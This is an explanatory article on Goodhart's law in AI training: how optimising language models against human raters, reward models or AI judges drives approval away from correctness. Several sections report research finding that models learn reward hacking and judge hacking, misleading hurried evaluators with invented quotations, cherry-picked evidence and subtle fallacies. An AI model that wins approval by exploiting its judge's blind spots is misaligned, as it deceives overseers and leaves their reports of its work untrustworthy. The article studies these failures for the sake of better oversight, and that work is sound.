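# When optimising for a judge's approval departs from the truth: Goodhart's law in AI oversight

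## What does it mean to optimise against a judge?

Developers often want AI systems to produce something they cannot define with a formula, such as a helpful reply or a sound summary. Instead, a judge assesses the system's outputs, and the developers adjust the system until the assessments improve. The judge may be a person, a model that predicts people's ratings, or another language model. Its verdict is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a system is optimised hard enough for approval, its outputs may become more convincing to the judge without becoming more correct.

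*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes it mislead people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training on people's ratings. In one task, a language model receives a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), a question about it, and two possible answers. The model picks an answer and writes an argument for it. A reader then has three minutes to decide whether the answer is right, though reading the passage properly would take about fifteen. Developers could collect thousands of these judgements and train the model to earn more favourable ones. The paper distinguishes three things that are often lumped together as "feedback".

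The goal is a correct answer, and for this dataset three to five people with no time limit decided which answer that was. The human verdict, a mark given by a hurried reader, is one step removed from the goal. Training needs far more marks than readers can supply, so developers usually train a second model to imitate the readers' marking. That model's output, the learned score, is two steps removed from the goal, and it is the only one of the three that the model in training (the "policy") receives.

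An error can enter at either step. Readers in a hurry take shortcuts and miss subtle mistakes, and Wen and colleagues cite evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive, flattering or long. The second step can copy these weaknesses into the score, and because it imitates the readers imperfectly, it also adds errors that no reader made. In one older experiment, a summarising model learned to score well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, by writing text that people could barely read. This sort of error is less dangerous, because a person who looks at the output can reject it. When the policy exploits a weakness that the score copied from the readers, they approve of the output too.

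The gap between the levels can be large. In a second task, Wen and colleagues gave people ten minutes to judge each computer program. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's unit tests (automatic checks that run the program on a given input), of which there were 34 on average. The human evaluators mostly tried two or three simple tests of their own. To mimic this habit, the researchers hand-wrote a training score that rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest unit tests. This score correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one human and another. Actual correctness correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.49. The score therefore matched the evaluators' verdicts better than actual correctness did, but a policy trained on it got no reward for passing the remaining tests, of which there were 32 on average.

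### Selecting and training on a score

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The number n sets the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the procedure favours outputs that score well. Suppose one output in twenty is wrong but so convincing that the judge scores it above all the rest. Best-of-n then selects a wrong output of this kind 5% of the time when n is 1, 40% of the time when n is 10, and more than 99% of the time when n is 100. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) covers the family of methods that work this way, keeping the model fixed and using the score only when it answers.

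In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times. Because each round starts from the model that the last one produced, training can arrive at answers that the original model would almost never have written, even in the largest practical number of drafts.

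Researchers measure how far the policy has moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a given prompt, take an answer y from the trained policy π, divide its probability under π by its probability under the starting model π₀, take the logarithm, and average over the answers that π gives:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over y from π of log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

If training has changed nothing, the result is zero. If the starting model was evenly split between two answers and the trained one gives the first of them 90% of the time, it is about 0.37. If the starting model gave that answer only 1% of the time and the trained one gives it 90% of the time, it is about 3.8. The measure therefore grows fastest when the policy starts giving answers it used to give very rarely, and the judge's past record is least informative about those answers.

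Developers commonly include this quantity in the training objective. The policy then maximises its average score minus τ times the KL divergence, where the developers choose τ. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that without this penalty the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect score. A larger τ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, but it doesn't ensure that the changes to the policy are improvements.

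### Where the score comes from

The learned score in the reading example comes from a reward model, a model that predicts human preferences. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and fit that number to the choices. The usual assumption is that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

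P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the odds are even. If A leads by one point, people are expected to pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself.

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of such comparisons. When someone asked who the president of South Africa was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that reply. The record contains the preference but not the reason for it. The second reply was more accurate, but it was also longer and more careful in tone, and a reward model has to infer from many such pairs which of these qualities people preferred. If accuracy and length usually go together in the data, the model can predict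 most of the preferences correctly while learning to reward length instead of accuracy.

RLHF is the whole process of taking a model that can follow instructions, collecting human preferences, fitting a reward model to them, and then using reinforcement learning to train the original model (the policy) to score well with the reward model. In some versions, people score the outputs directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and treats overoptimisation as a persistent hazard. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the score still rises while performance on the goal stalls or falls.

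Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model as the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Google DeepMind. The judge reads a mathematics question and the policy's solution, then votes on whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times independently, and the reward is the share of favourable votes, so six out of eight earns 0.75. This method is cheap and works for almost any task that can be described in words, but it replaces a human reader's blind spots with a model's.

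Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge's opinion with a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer, or runs the code against tests, and sets the reward based on the result. When developers have a reliable check, both steps away from the goal disappear or nearly disappear. Some gap can remain because a check with too few tests is still a proxy, and a matching final answer gives little information about the reasoning that led to it. RLVR can't be used for tasks where nobody can write a check.

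Two other set-ups change what the judge hears. In consultancy, one model argues to a judge for an answer, which may be right or wrong, and no opponent replies. In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge, and training rewards the winner. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, a proposer gives a solution and a critic attacks it. If the proposer's reward from the judge is r, the critic's is 1 − r. The models in a debate are still rewarded according to the judge's verdict rather than the truth, but each debate includes an opponent that gains by pointing out errors.

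### Goodhart's law

People suspected that measures fail under this kind of pressure long before there were language models. In the early 1970s, British officials relied on a stable statistical relation between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates, and it broke down within a couple of years. Similar relations failed abroad, and the worst failure was nearly always in the one for whichever definition of money the central bank had adopted as its guide. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a half-joking footnote to a 1975 conference paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that the American social scientist Donald Campbell arguably had the idea first. From 1969 onwards,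 Campbell argued that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it. He cited a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors by their pupils' gains on a test; the contractors taught the pupils the answers. The wording that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*, which drew on an earlier chapter by Keith Hoskin. Manheim and Garrabrant give the most useful definition for AI, in which optimisation itself breaks the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, and they distinguish four mechanisms by which this can happen.

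### Why the judge is often the weaker party

Optimising for a judge's approval would be harmless if the judge never erred. Real judges fall short of the models they assess, for several reasons. One is that they have less time. The reader has three minutes, while the model has processed every word of the passage. Judges also see less of the work. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the policy works through a problem in private before it writes its solution, and the judge sees only the solution. Judges can also be less capable than the models they assess. Kenton and colleagues point out that a natural way to develop AI is to have the previous generation of models judge the next one in training, and they chose their models to mimic this. Their judge got about two thirds of the problems right when it had to solve them itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed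 it, while the judge stayed the same.

A judge with this weakness can still be useful, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. But there will be some errors the judge can't detect, and the policy will be able to produce more of them as it improves.

Developers accept a weak judge when they have nothing better for the task. If they had a reliable answer key, they would train on it directly. They don't have one for open-ended research, or for summaries of very long records of a software agent's work, so they also cannot tell from the judge's score when training has begun to do harm. Measuring that harm requires an independent record of which answers are correct (the ground truth), which is missing in the cases that matter most. Researchers therefore usually choose a task that does have an answer key, such as mathematics, keep the key out of training, and use it only to check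 the judge afterwards. This gives exact measurements for that task, but researchers have to assume how well they carry over to research or long summaries, where even experts may disagree about what a correct answer is.

### Good reasons and other means

A rise in approval is not itself a sign of trouble. A model that learns to explain a correct answer more clearly will persuade more readers, and so it should. The trouble is that the approval rate alone does not distinguish this from its opposite. It is a sum of two parts:

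approval = P(right) × P(accept | right) + P(wrong) × P(accept | wrong)

The last factor is the judge's false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts as correct. Suppose that a model is right half the time, and that the judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The judge then approves 60% of all answers. Training could raise this to 70% in three ways, of which only the third is a failure. It could make the model right three quarters of the time, while the judge's acceptance rates stay the same. It could make the right answers so clear that the judge accepts all of them. Or it could raise the judge's acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 60%, with no change to the right ones.

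That failure is called judge hacking, which means winning approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by meeting the goal. A model can do it without intending to deceive. Wen and colleagues describe arguments that cherry-pick evidence from the passage or invent it, and others that are coherent but rest on a subtle fallacy. A model with the wrong answer can use these as easily as a model with the right one, so they don't help the judge tell which answer is right. Quotations that the judge can find in the passage do help, because the passage usually contains better ones for the right answer.

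The two kinds of persuasion can also occur in the same output. A model may pick the correct answer and support it with an invented quotation. This counts as a success when scored against an answer key, and training on the judge's approval reinforces the quotation along with the correct choice. Kenton and colleagues would not detect such a case from their accuracy figures, because their judge rules on the final answer and not on the reasoning. The same is true of any experiment that checks only an argument's conclusion.

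## Why does selecting on an imperfect judgement lead away from the goal?

A judge can be right nearly all the time and still lead a selection procedure to wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the judge scores each of them 2. Another 48% are plainly wrong and score 1, and the remaining 2% are wrong but polished and score 3. If this judge compares a random correct answer with a random wrong one, it prefers the correct one 96% of the time. Its scores correlate with correctness at 0.86, far above the 0.49 that Wen and colleagues found for human verdicts on computer programs.

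Best-of-n returns a correct answer if none of the n drafts is polished but wrong and at least one is correct. The chance that no draft is polished but wrong is 0.98^n. Subtracting the chance that every draft is plainly wrong gives

P(correct) = 0.98^n − 0.48^n

| Drafts (n) | Chance of a correct answer | Judge's average score for the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.54 |
| 2 | 73% | 1.81 |
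| 5 | 88% | 2.07 |
| 10 | 82% | 2.18 |
| 35 | 49% | 2.51 |
| 100 | 13% | 2.87 |

The first few drafts help a lot, because they usually include a correct answer that beats the plainly wrong ones. After five, each extra draft mostly adds another chance of drawing a polished wrong answer. By 35 drafts, it would be better to take a single answer without any selection. The average score of the selected answer rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would think the answers were steadily improving. The same judge makes its worst error on 2% of the model's answers, but on 87% of the answers that best-of-100 returns.

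The highest-scoring draft is often the one that the judge overestimated most. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who overestimated the item most.

A judge that only accepts or rejects tends to do less damage, because it can't rank a wrong answer above a right one when it accepts both. In the earlier case, the model is right half the time, and the judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The judge accepts two right answers for every wrong one, so if the system keeps drawing until the judge accepts something, the result is right two thirds of the time, however long the search. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that, in general, false acceptances over N drafts lower the success rate by at most N times the false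 positive rate. If a judge accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, false acceptances over ten drafts therefore lower the success rate by at most one percentage point. With many drafts, the success rate levels off.

Real workloads mix easy and hard problems, which makes long searches riskier. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines code that passes its tests but may contain subtle bugs. The model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, and an accepted answer on the remaining hard tasks is more likely to be a false positive. If false positives do harm, the best number of drafts is low even when drafts are free, and it can be zero. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) puts the chance that an accepted answer is wrong at (1 − α)ε/ρ, where α is the share of drafts that are right, ε the false positive rate and ρ the share that the judge accepts. If ε is 1% and the judge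 accepts every right answer, about 1% of accepted answers are wrong when it accepts half of all drafts, rising to about half when it accepts one draft in fifty.

### Four ways for score and goal to come apart

The worked example does not explain why the judge overrates polished answers. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that could explain it, and these require different remedies. Garrabrant had introduced the mechanisms in a 2017 forum post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

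Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a hundred hurried readers each mark a different argument, the argument with the top mark is probably good, but it probably also had a generous reader, so its mark overstates its quality. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. This is the mildest of the four forms, since the top-scoring argument is still the best choice given the marks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form to overcome, because anyone who knows how noisy the marks are can work out how much to discount them.

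In extremal Goodhart, selection picks outputs unlike those in which people observed the link between score and goal. Garrabrant's example is basketball, where height helps, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall and needed leg braces to walk. In persuasion, precise detail usually suggests that the writer has read the source, but an argument that maximises the judge's score may have far more detail than the source supports, much of it invented. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The judge's rule may have been a simplification that happened to fit ordinary cases, or it may have been correct for those cases while the relationship between score and goal is different in extreme ones.

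Causal Goodhart arises when a feature accompanies quality without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that rewards length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case that fits this description. After a prompt change led a system to adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of its explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

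Garrabrant's test for the causal form of Goodhart's law is whether the problem goes away when one only picks among existing outputs. By that test, best-of-n is safer than training, because a long draft the model happened to write is likely to be informative, whereas training can teach the model to pad. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the term "causal" more loosely, applying it to selection as well.

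Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aim. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, a model that must defend a wrong answer in a consultancy gains by learning which signs the judge trusts and supplying them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this mechanism out because the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its findings might not hold for stronger ones.

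*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply on the same forum, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that the regressional form is hardly what the original law was about. The second objection seems historically right, because Goodhart wrote about relations that collapsed when officials tried to use them for control, whereas a lucky mark doesn't depend on anyone reacting. But the regressional form is the simplest to analyse, and it shows how much harm noise can do by itself.

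### Normally distributed errors

Let G be the value of an output according to the goal, and let the judge's score be M = G + error. Suppose that G follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the error is independent of G and normal with mean 0 and variance s². The expected goal value of an output with score M is then

E[G | M] = M / (1 + s²)

If the error varies as much as the goal does (s = 1), the goal accounts for half of a high score on average, and error accounts for the rest. The best of 10 drafts has an average score of about 2.2 and an average goal value of 1.1. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. More selection still helps, but a hundred times as many drafts only doubles the goal value. The score also overstates the goal by more, 2.3 instead of 1.1.

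El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine the correlation between score and goal among the top-scoring outputs. With normal distributions, this correlation falls towards zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, the score remains informative until selection is stricter than about one output in 5 × 10²¹.

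Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and goal are independent. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if better outputs tend to receive more generous errors. For high thresholds m, and provided that a is greater than b,

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

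With c = 0 and a = 1, this gives the same factor as before, 1/(1 + s²). Majka and El-Mhamdi call the outcome benign, because the goal value keeps rising even though the correlation at the top fades. The condition a > b guarantees that a + c, the covariance between goal and score, is positive. Without it, a + c can be negative, and then selection lowers the goal value from the first step. The normal model can't produce the rise and fall of the worked example, because its expected goal value is a straight-line function of the score, so selection either helps at every level or harms at every level.

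### Heavy-tailed errors

Under a normal distribution, errors many times the usual size almost never occur. They are more common under heavy-tailed distributions, in which the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Financial returns, with their occasional enormous gains and losses, are an example.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that such errors can cancel the whole benefit of selection. Their theorem assumes that error and goal are independent, that the goal value has a finite mean, that the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly strengthened sense, and that the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's. Then

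E[G | M ≥ t] → E[G] as t → ∞

If the error's tail is heavy enough, outputs that score above an extremely high threshold are on average no better than unselected ones. An output can only score that high through an enormous error or an enormous goal value, and enormous errors are far more common. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is instead light enough and the goal value has no upper limit, the expected goal value grows without bound as the threshold rises.

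El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. When the goal value lies between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential distribution, raising the selection threshold increases the average goal value until it reaches a plateau. When the error has a power-law tail, the average goal value first rises, then falls back to the average without selection. The fall happens because a worse output needs a larger error to clear the threshold, and the larger the power-law error needed, the further the actual error is likely to exceed it. Among outputs that clear a high threshold, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores.

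For this heavy-tailed case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective one can safely be. If the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits don't apply in general, since in the worked example the correlation is 0.86 and selection kept helping up to the best of five.

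The effect of selection depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the goal's. When both follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the score becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the highest-scoring options. When the error's tail is heavier, the relation between score and goal eventually reverses, but this can require very tight selection. In one of their examples, the harm starts only when selection is tighter than about one in four million, so a developer could test the score at every ordinary level of selection and see nothing wrong.

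### What a KL penalty can't guarantee

Developers who train with a KL penalty hope to keep the policy where the score is still reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. If the scores of the starting model's outputs are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy has an average score above the target and a KL divergence below the limit. The proof covers systems that build an output step by step and are scored only on the finished text, as in RLHF.

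The policy in the proof behaves like the starting model almost all the time and very rarely gives an output with an enormous score. If the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. Raising their share to 1% adds about 10 points or more to the average score, with a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.15. Raising the share of scores above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the scores were normally distributed with variance 1, the same 10-point gain would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

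If the goal value is light-tailed, a policy this close to its starting point can barely improve the goal value. The average score can therefore be arbitrarily high while the goal value stays almost where it began. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. This part of their argument doesn't require error and goal to be independent.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, the score and KL divergence are more likely to both grow, so the goal value could grow too. They worry more about developers holding the KL divergence at a fixed target. A light-tailed or bounded score would rule out the catastrophe, but a bound causes problems when the true values can be extreme. For instance, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid the largest losses.

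Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They tested two open models, a Pythia 1.4B-based model and Starling 7B-alpha, on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They then searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35. The catastrophe requires the opposite, a large gain in score with a small KL divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't exclude rarer and larger errors, but neither model showed any sign of them.

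Light tails don't make the penalty sufficient, however. The scores in the worked example never leave the range from 1 to 3, and KL-penalised training would still go wrong. As Khalaf and colleagues note, the policy that exactly maximises average score minus τ times the KL divergence is a reweighted version of the starting model:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(score(y)/τ)

For the three groups of answers, this gives 68% correct answers at τ = 1 and a peak of 72% at τ = 0.63. The share of correct answers falls to 31% at τ = 0.25 and approaches zero as τ does. The penalty helps only if the developers choose τ well, and they can't determine the right value from the judge's scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyses RLHF as the same kind of reweighting and also finds that it can amplify the errors of a misaligned score.

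A policy can also move away from the goal while its KL divergence from the starting model stays small. One that gives the polished wrong answers 20% of the time instead of 2% can have a KL divergence of only 0.3. Wahi points out more generally that a small change can concentrate on an exploit close to the starting model, while a large one may go in a direction where the judge is accurate.

### Errors that depend on the answer

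*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports measurements in which quality falls under strong optimisation. That should not happen if the errors of real reward models are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence is the assumption that fails.

They give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The judge scores outputs perfectly unless their quality is between −1 and 1, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from outputs in that range, because a large error there is far more likely than very high quality. The expected quality of the selected outputs therefore can't rise much above 1, however high the threshold. If the errors were independent of quality, expected quality would keep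 rising with the threshold.

When an imperfect judge marks answers right or wrong, the error can't be independent of whether the answer is right. If the goal and the verdict are each either 0 or 1, the judge can only underrate a right answer or overrate a wrong one. Results that assume independence therefore can't be applied directly to a judge who accepts or rejects solutions.

Dependence between the error and the goal can also make the outcome much worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which low goal values tend to come with large, heavy-tailed errors. As selection tightens, the expected goal value falls to zero, the lowest value possible. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so heavier tails aren't always worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which the goal has no lower limit. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but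 its tail is heavier for worse outputs. The expected goal value then falls without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated choosing a recommendation system using a measure that underestimates how much past recommendations will shape what a user says they want. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best candidate had a goal value of 56,539, but the one that the measure ranked highest had a goal value of 986. They present this as a simple illustration, not as evidence about any real platform.

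### Can a proxy be impossible to hack?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe whatever the optimiser does. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy scores higher on the proxy while another scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

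Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed plan, because the kitchen is never worth enough to reverse a ranking.

This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that cleans the attic and bedroom on 60% of days, and nothing on the rest, with one that cleans the attic and kitchen every day. Their average proxy rewards are 1.2 and 1, but their average true rewards are 1.2 and 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include every way of randomising, any unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rate them all the same. This is because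 average reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy does each thing. If policies can vary these frequencies freely, two rewards with different weights will rank some pair of policies differently. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal according to the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

For a finite list of policies, by contrast, a useful unhackable proxy exists provided that the frequencies with which the policies visit each situation and take each action do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which was missing from the original theorem. But language models sample their words from probabilities that training adjusts continuously, so they are closer to the case in which no useful unhackable proxy exists.

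Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and can't be safely optimised. Their theorem supports the first claim much more directly than the second, and they acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". One pair of policies in the wrong order is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never come near either of them. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, which an optimiser is unlikely to find.

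*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what developers worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a starting policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the starting one. By this definition, best-of-n in the worked example counts as hacking from 35 drafts on. Between 6 and 34 drafts, the true reward is past its peak but still higher than with no selection.

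### When optimising the proxy is still the best course

None of these results makes divergence inevitable. Best-of-n avoids it if the expected goal value at each score never falls as the score rises, all the way to the top of the range. Each extra draft shifts the choice towards higher scores, so under this condition it can't lower the expected goal value of the chosen output. Wahi gives the easiest case, a judge who overrates every output by the same amount and so still ranks them perfectly. The normal model with independent errors also meets the condition. The worked example fails it only at the top, where a score of 3 always means a wrong answer.

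Khalaf and colleagues describe how, as selection on a score gets stronger, the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Their theorem that the reward changes direction at most once can't hold for every judge. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 in the worked example were correct and so good that the judge scored it 4. Accuracy would then change direction twice, peaking at five drafts, falling to about 4% at 200 and recovering to 63% at 10,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar second rise in numerical calculations with one kind of skewed error, though they had doubts about the calculations' reliability.

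The effect of an error also depends on how the bad output's score compares with those of other outputs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of harmful error in reinforcement learning. If a bad output scores higher than the best output, maximising the score can lead to reward hacking. If the bad output scores lower than the best but above the policy's current average, training may linger around it, which slows progress without reversing it.

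Limited optimisation can be worthwhile even with a proxy that would eventually fail. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of this, called Goldilocks' Law. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe, but if its capabilities are constrained enough, it can do better than the status quo.

Whether maximising a proxy does harm also depends on the starting point. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* considers goals whose parts compete for the same resources when the proxy measures only some of those parts. Maximising the proxy then drives every part it leaves out to its minimum. In one example, the true value is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. The best achievable total is about 6.6, and maximising the proxy gives about 4.25. That is worse than starting with 3 of each, a total of 6,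 but better than starting with 2 of each, a total of 4. By the same reasoning, an already accurate model has more to lose than one that mostly guesses when both are trained on a judge who notices only clarity.

In Neth's example, maximising the proxy gives a total about 2.4 points below the best achievable. Neth points out that the proxy is still the better choice if measuring the true goal would lose more than that. To make this comparison for a judge, developers need at least a rough estimate of how good its highest-scoring outputs really are.

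## How do automated judges fail as training pushes on them?

Human ratings of the highest-scoring outputs would show where a judge's score stops tracking the goal, but plotting that reliably takes more ratings than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they defined as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against one smaller model at a time and checked how the gold model scored the results.

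The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

R is zero for the starting policy, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β sets how fast that gain shrinks as the policy moves away from its starting point. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold at the start, where its slope would be infinite, so its α is easiest to read as the gold score at d = 1. In both formulas, a larger β means an earlier and lower peak.

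Setting each formula's slope to zero shows that best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β and reinforcement learning at d = e^(α/β − 1). Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times its own. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, with a gold score of 1. The KL divergence of best-of-n is only log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak would take about 150 drafts, and losing the whole gain would take about 24 million. Reinforcement learning has no similar logarithm to slow the growth of d. In the runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

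Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, so the best argument for the formulas is that they predict new results. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 drafts, and it still fit when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000. They attribute the β term, which makes the curve fall, mainly to extremal Goodhart, where the policy produces answers outside the range the reward model was trained on.

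### What larger reward models and more data changed

Larger reward models gave a higher peak gold score. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same at every size, while β fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The early gains were therefore no larger, but the decline began later. The peak is sensitive to β in this formula, doubling if β falls from a third of α to a quarter.

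More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons changed nothing.

Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold score, even though a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's weak points sooner. They tested only two sizes, so this is thin evidence about much larger models.

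A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues suspected that other training settings could change this. They were more hopeful about fresh labels. If developers split the same distance d into k rounds, training a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gold score of β × d × log k. Four rounds would give about 2.4 times a single round's peak gold score. This calculation from the fitted curve assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

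The test could not detect any gap between the gold model's score and what people want, because the gold model is only a stand-in for people. The curves also leave out deliberate manipulation of the reward model, which the models of 2022 could not do. Experiments in 2026 encountered both problems.

### A score for sounding like a lawyer

Training can also do harm without an initial rise. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on yes-or-no legal questions such as whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay. Their proxy is a hand-written formula that adds up three surface features of the answer, regardless of whether the answer is right: the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length (0.3). The formula measures each feature in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and caps it at three.

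Over about 15,000 reward calls, each scoring one answer, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7. The researchers also logged a true reward, which they did not use in training. It gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The true reward stayed flat, close to zero.

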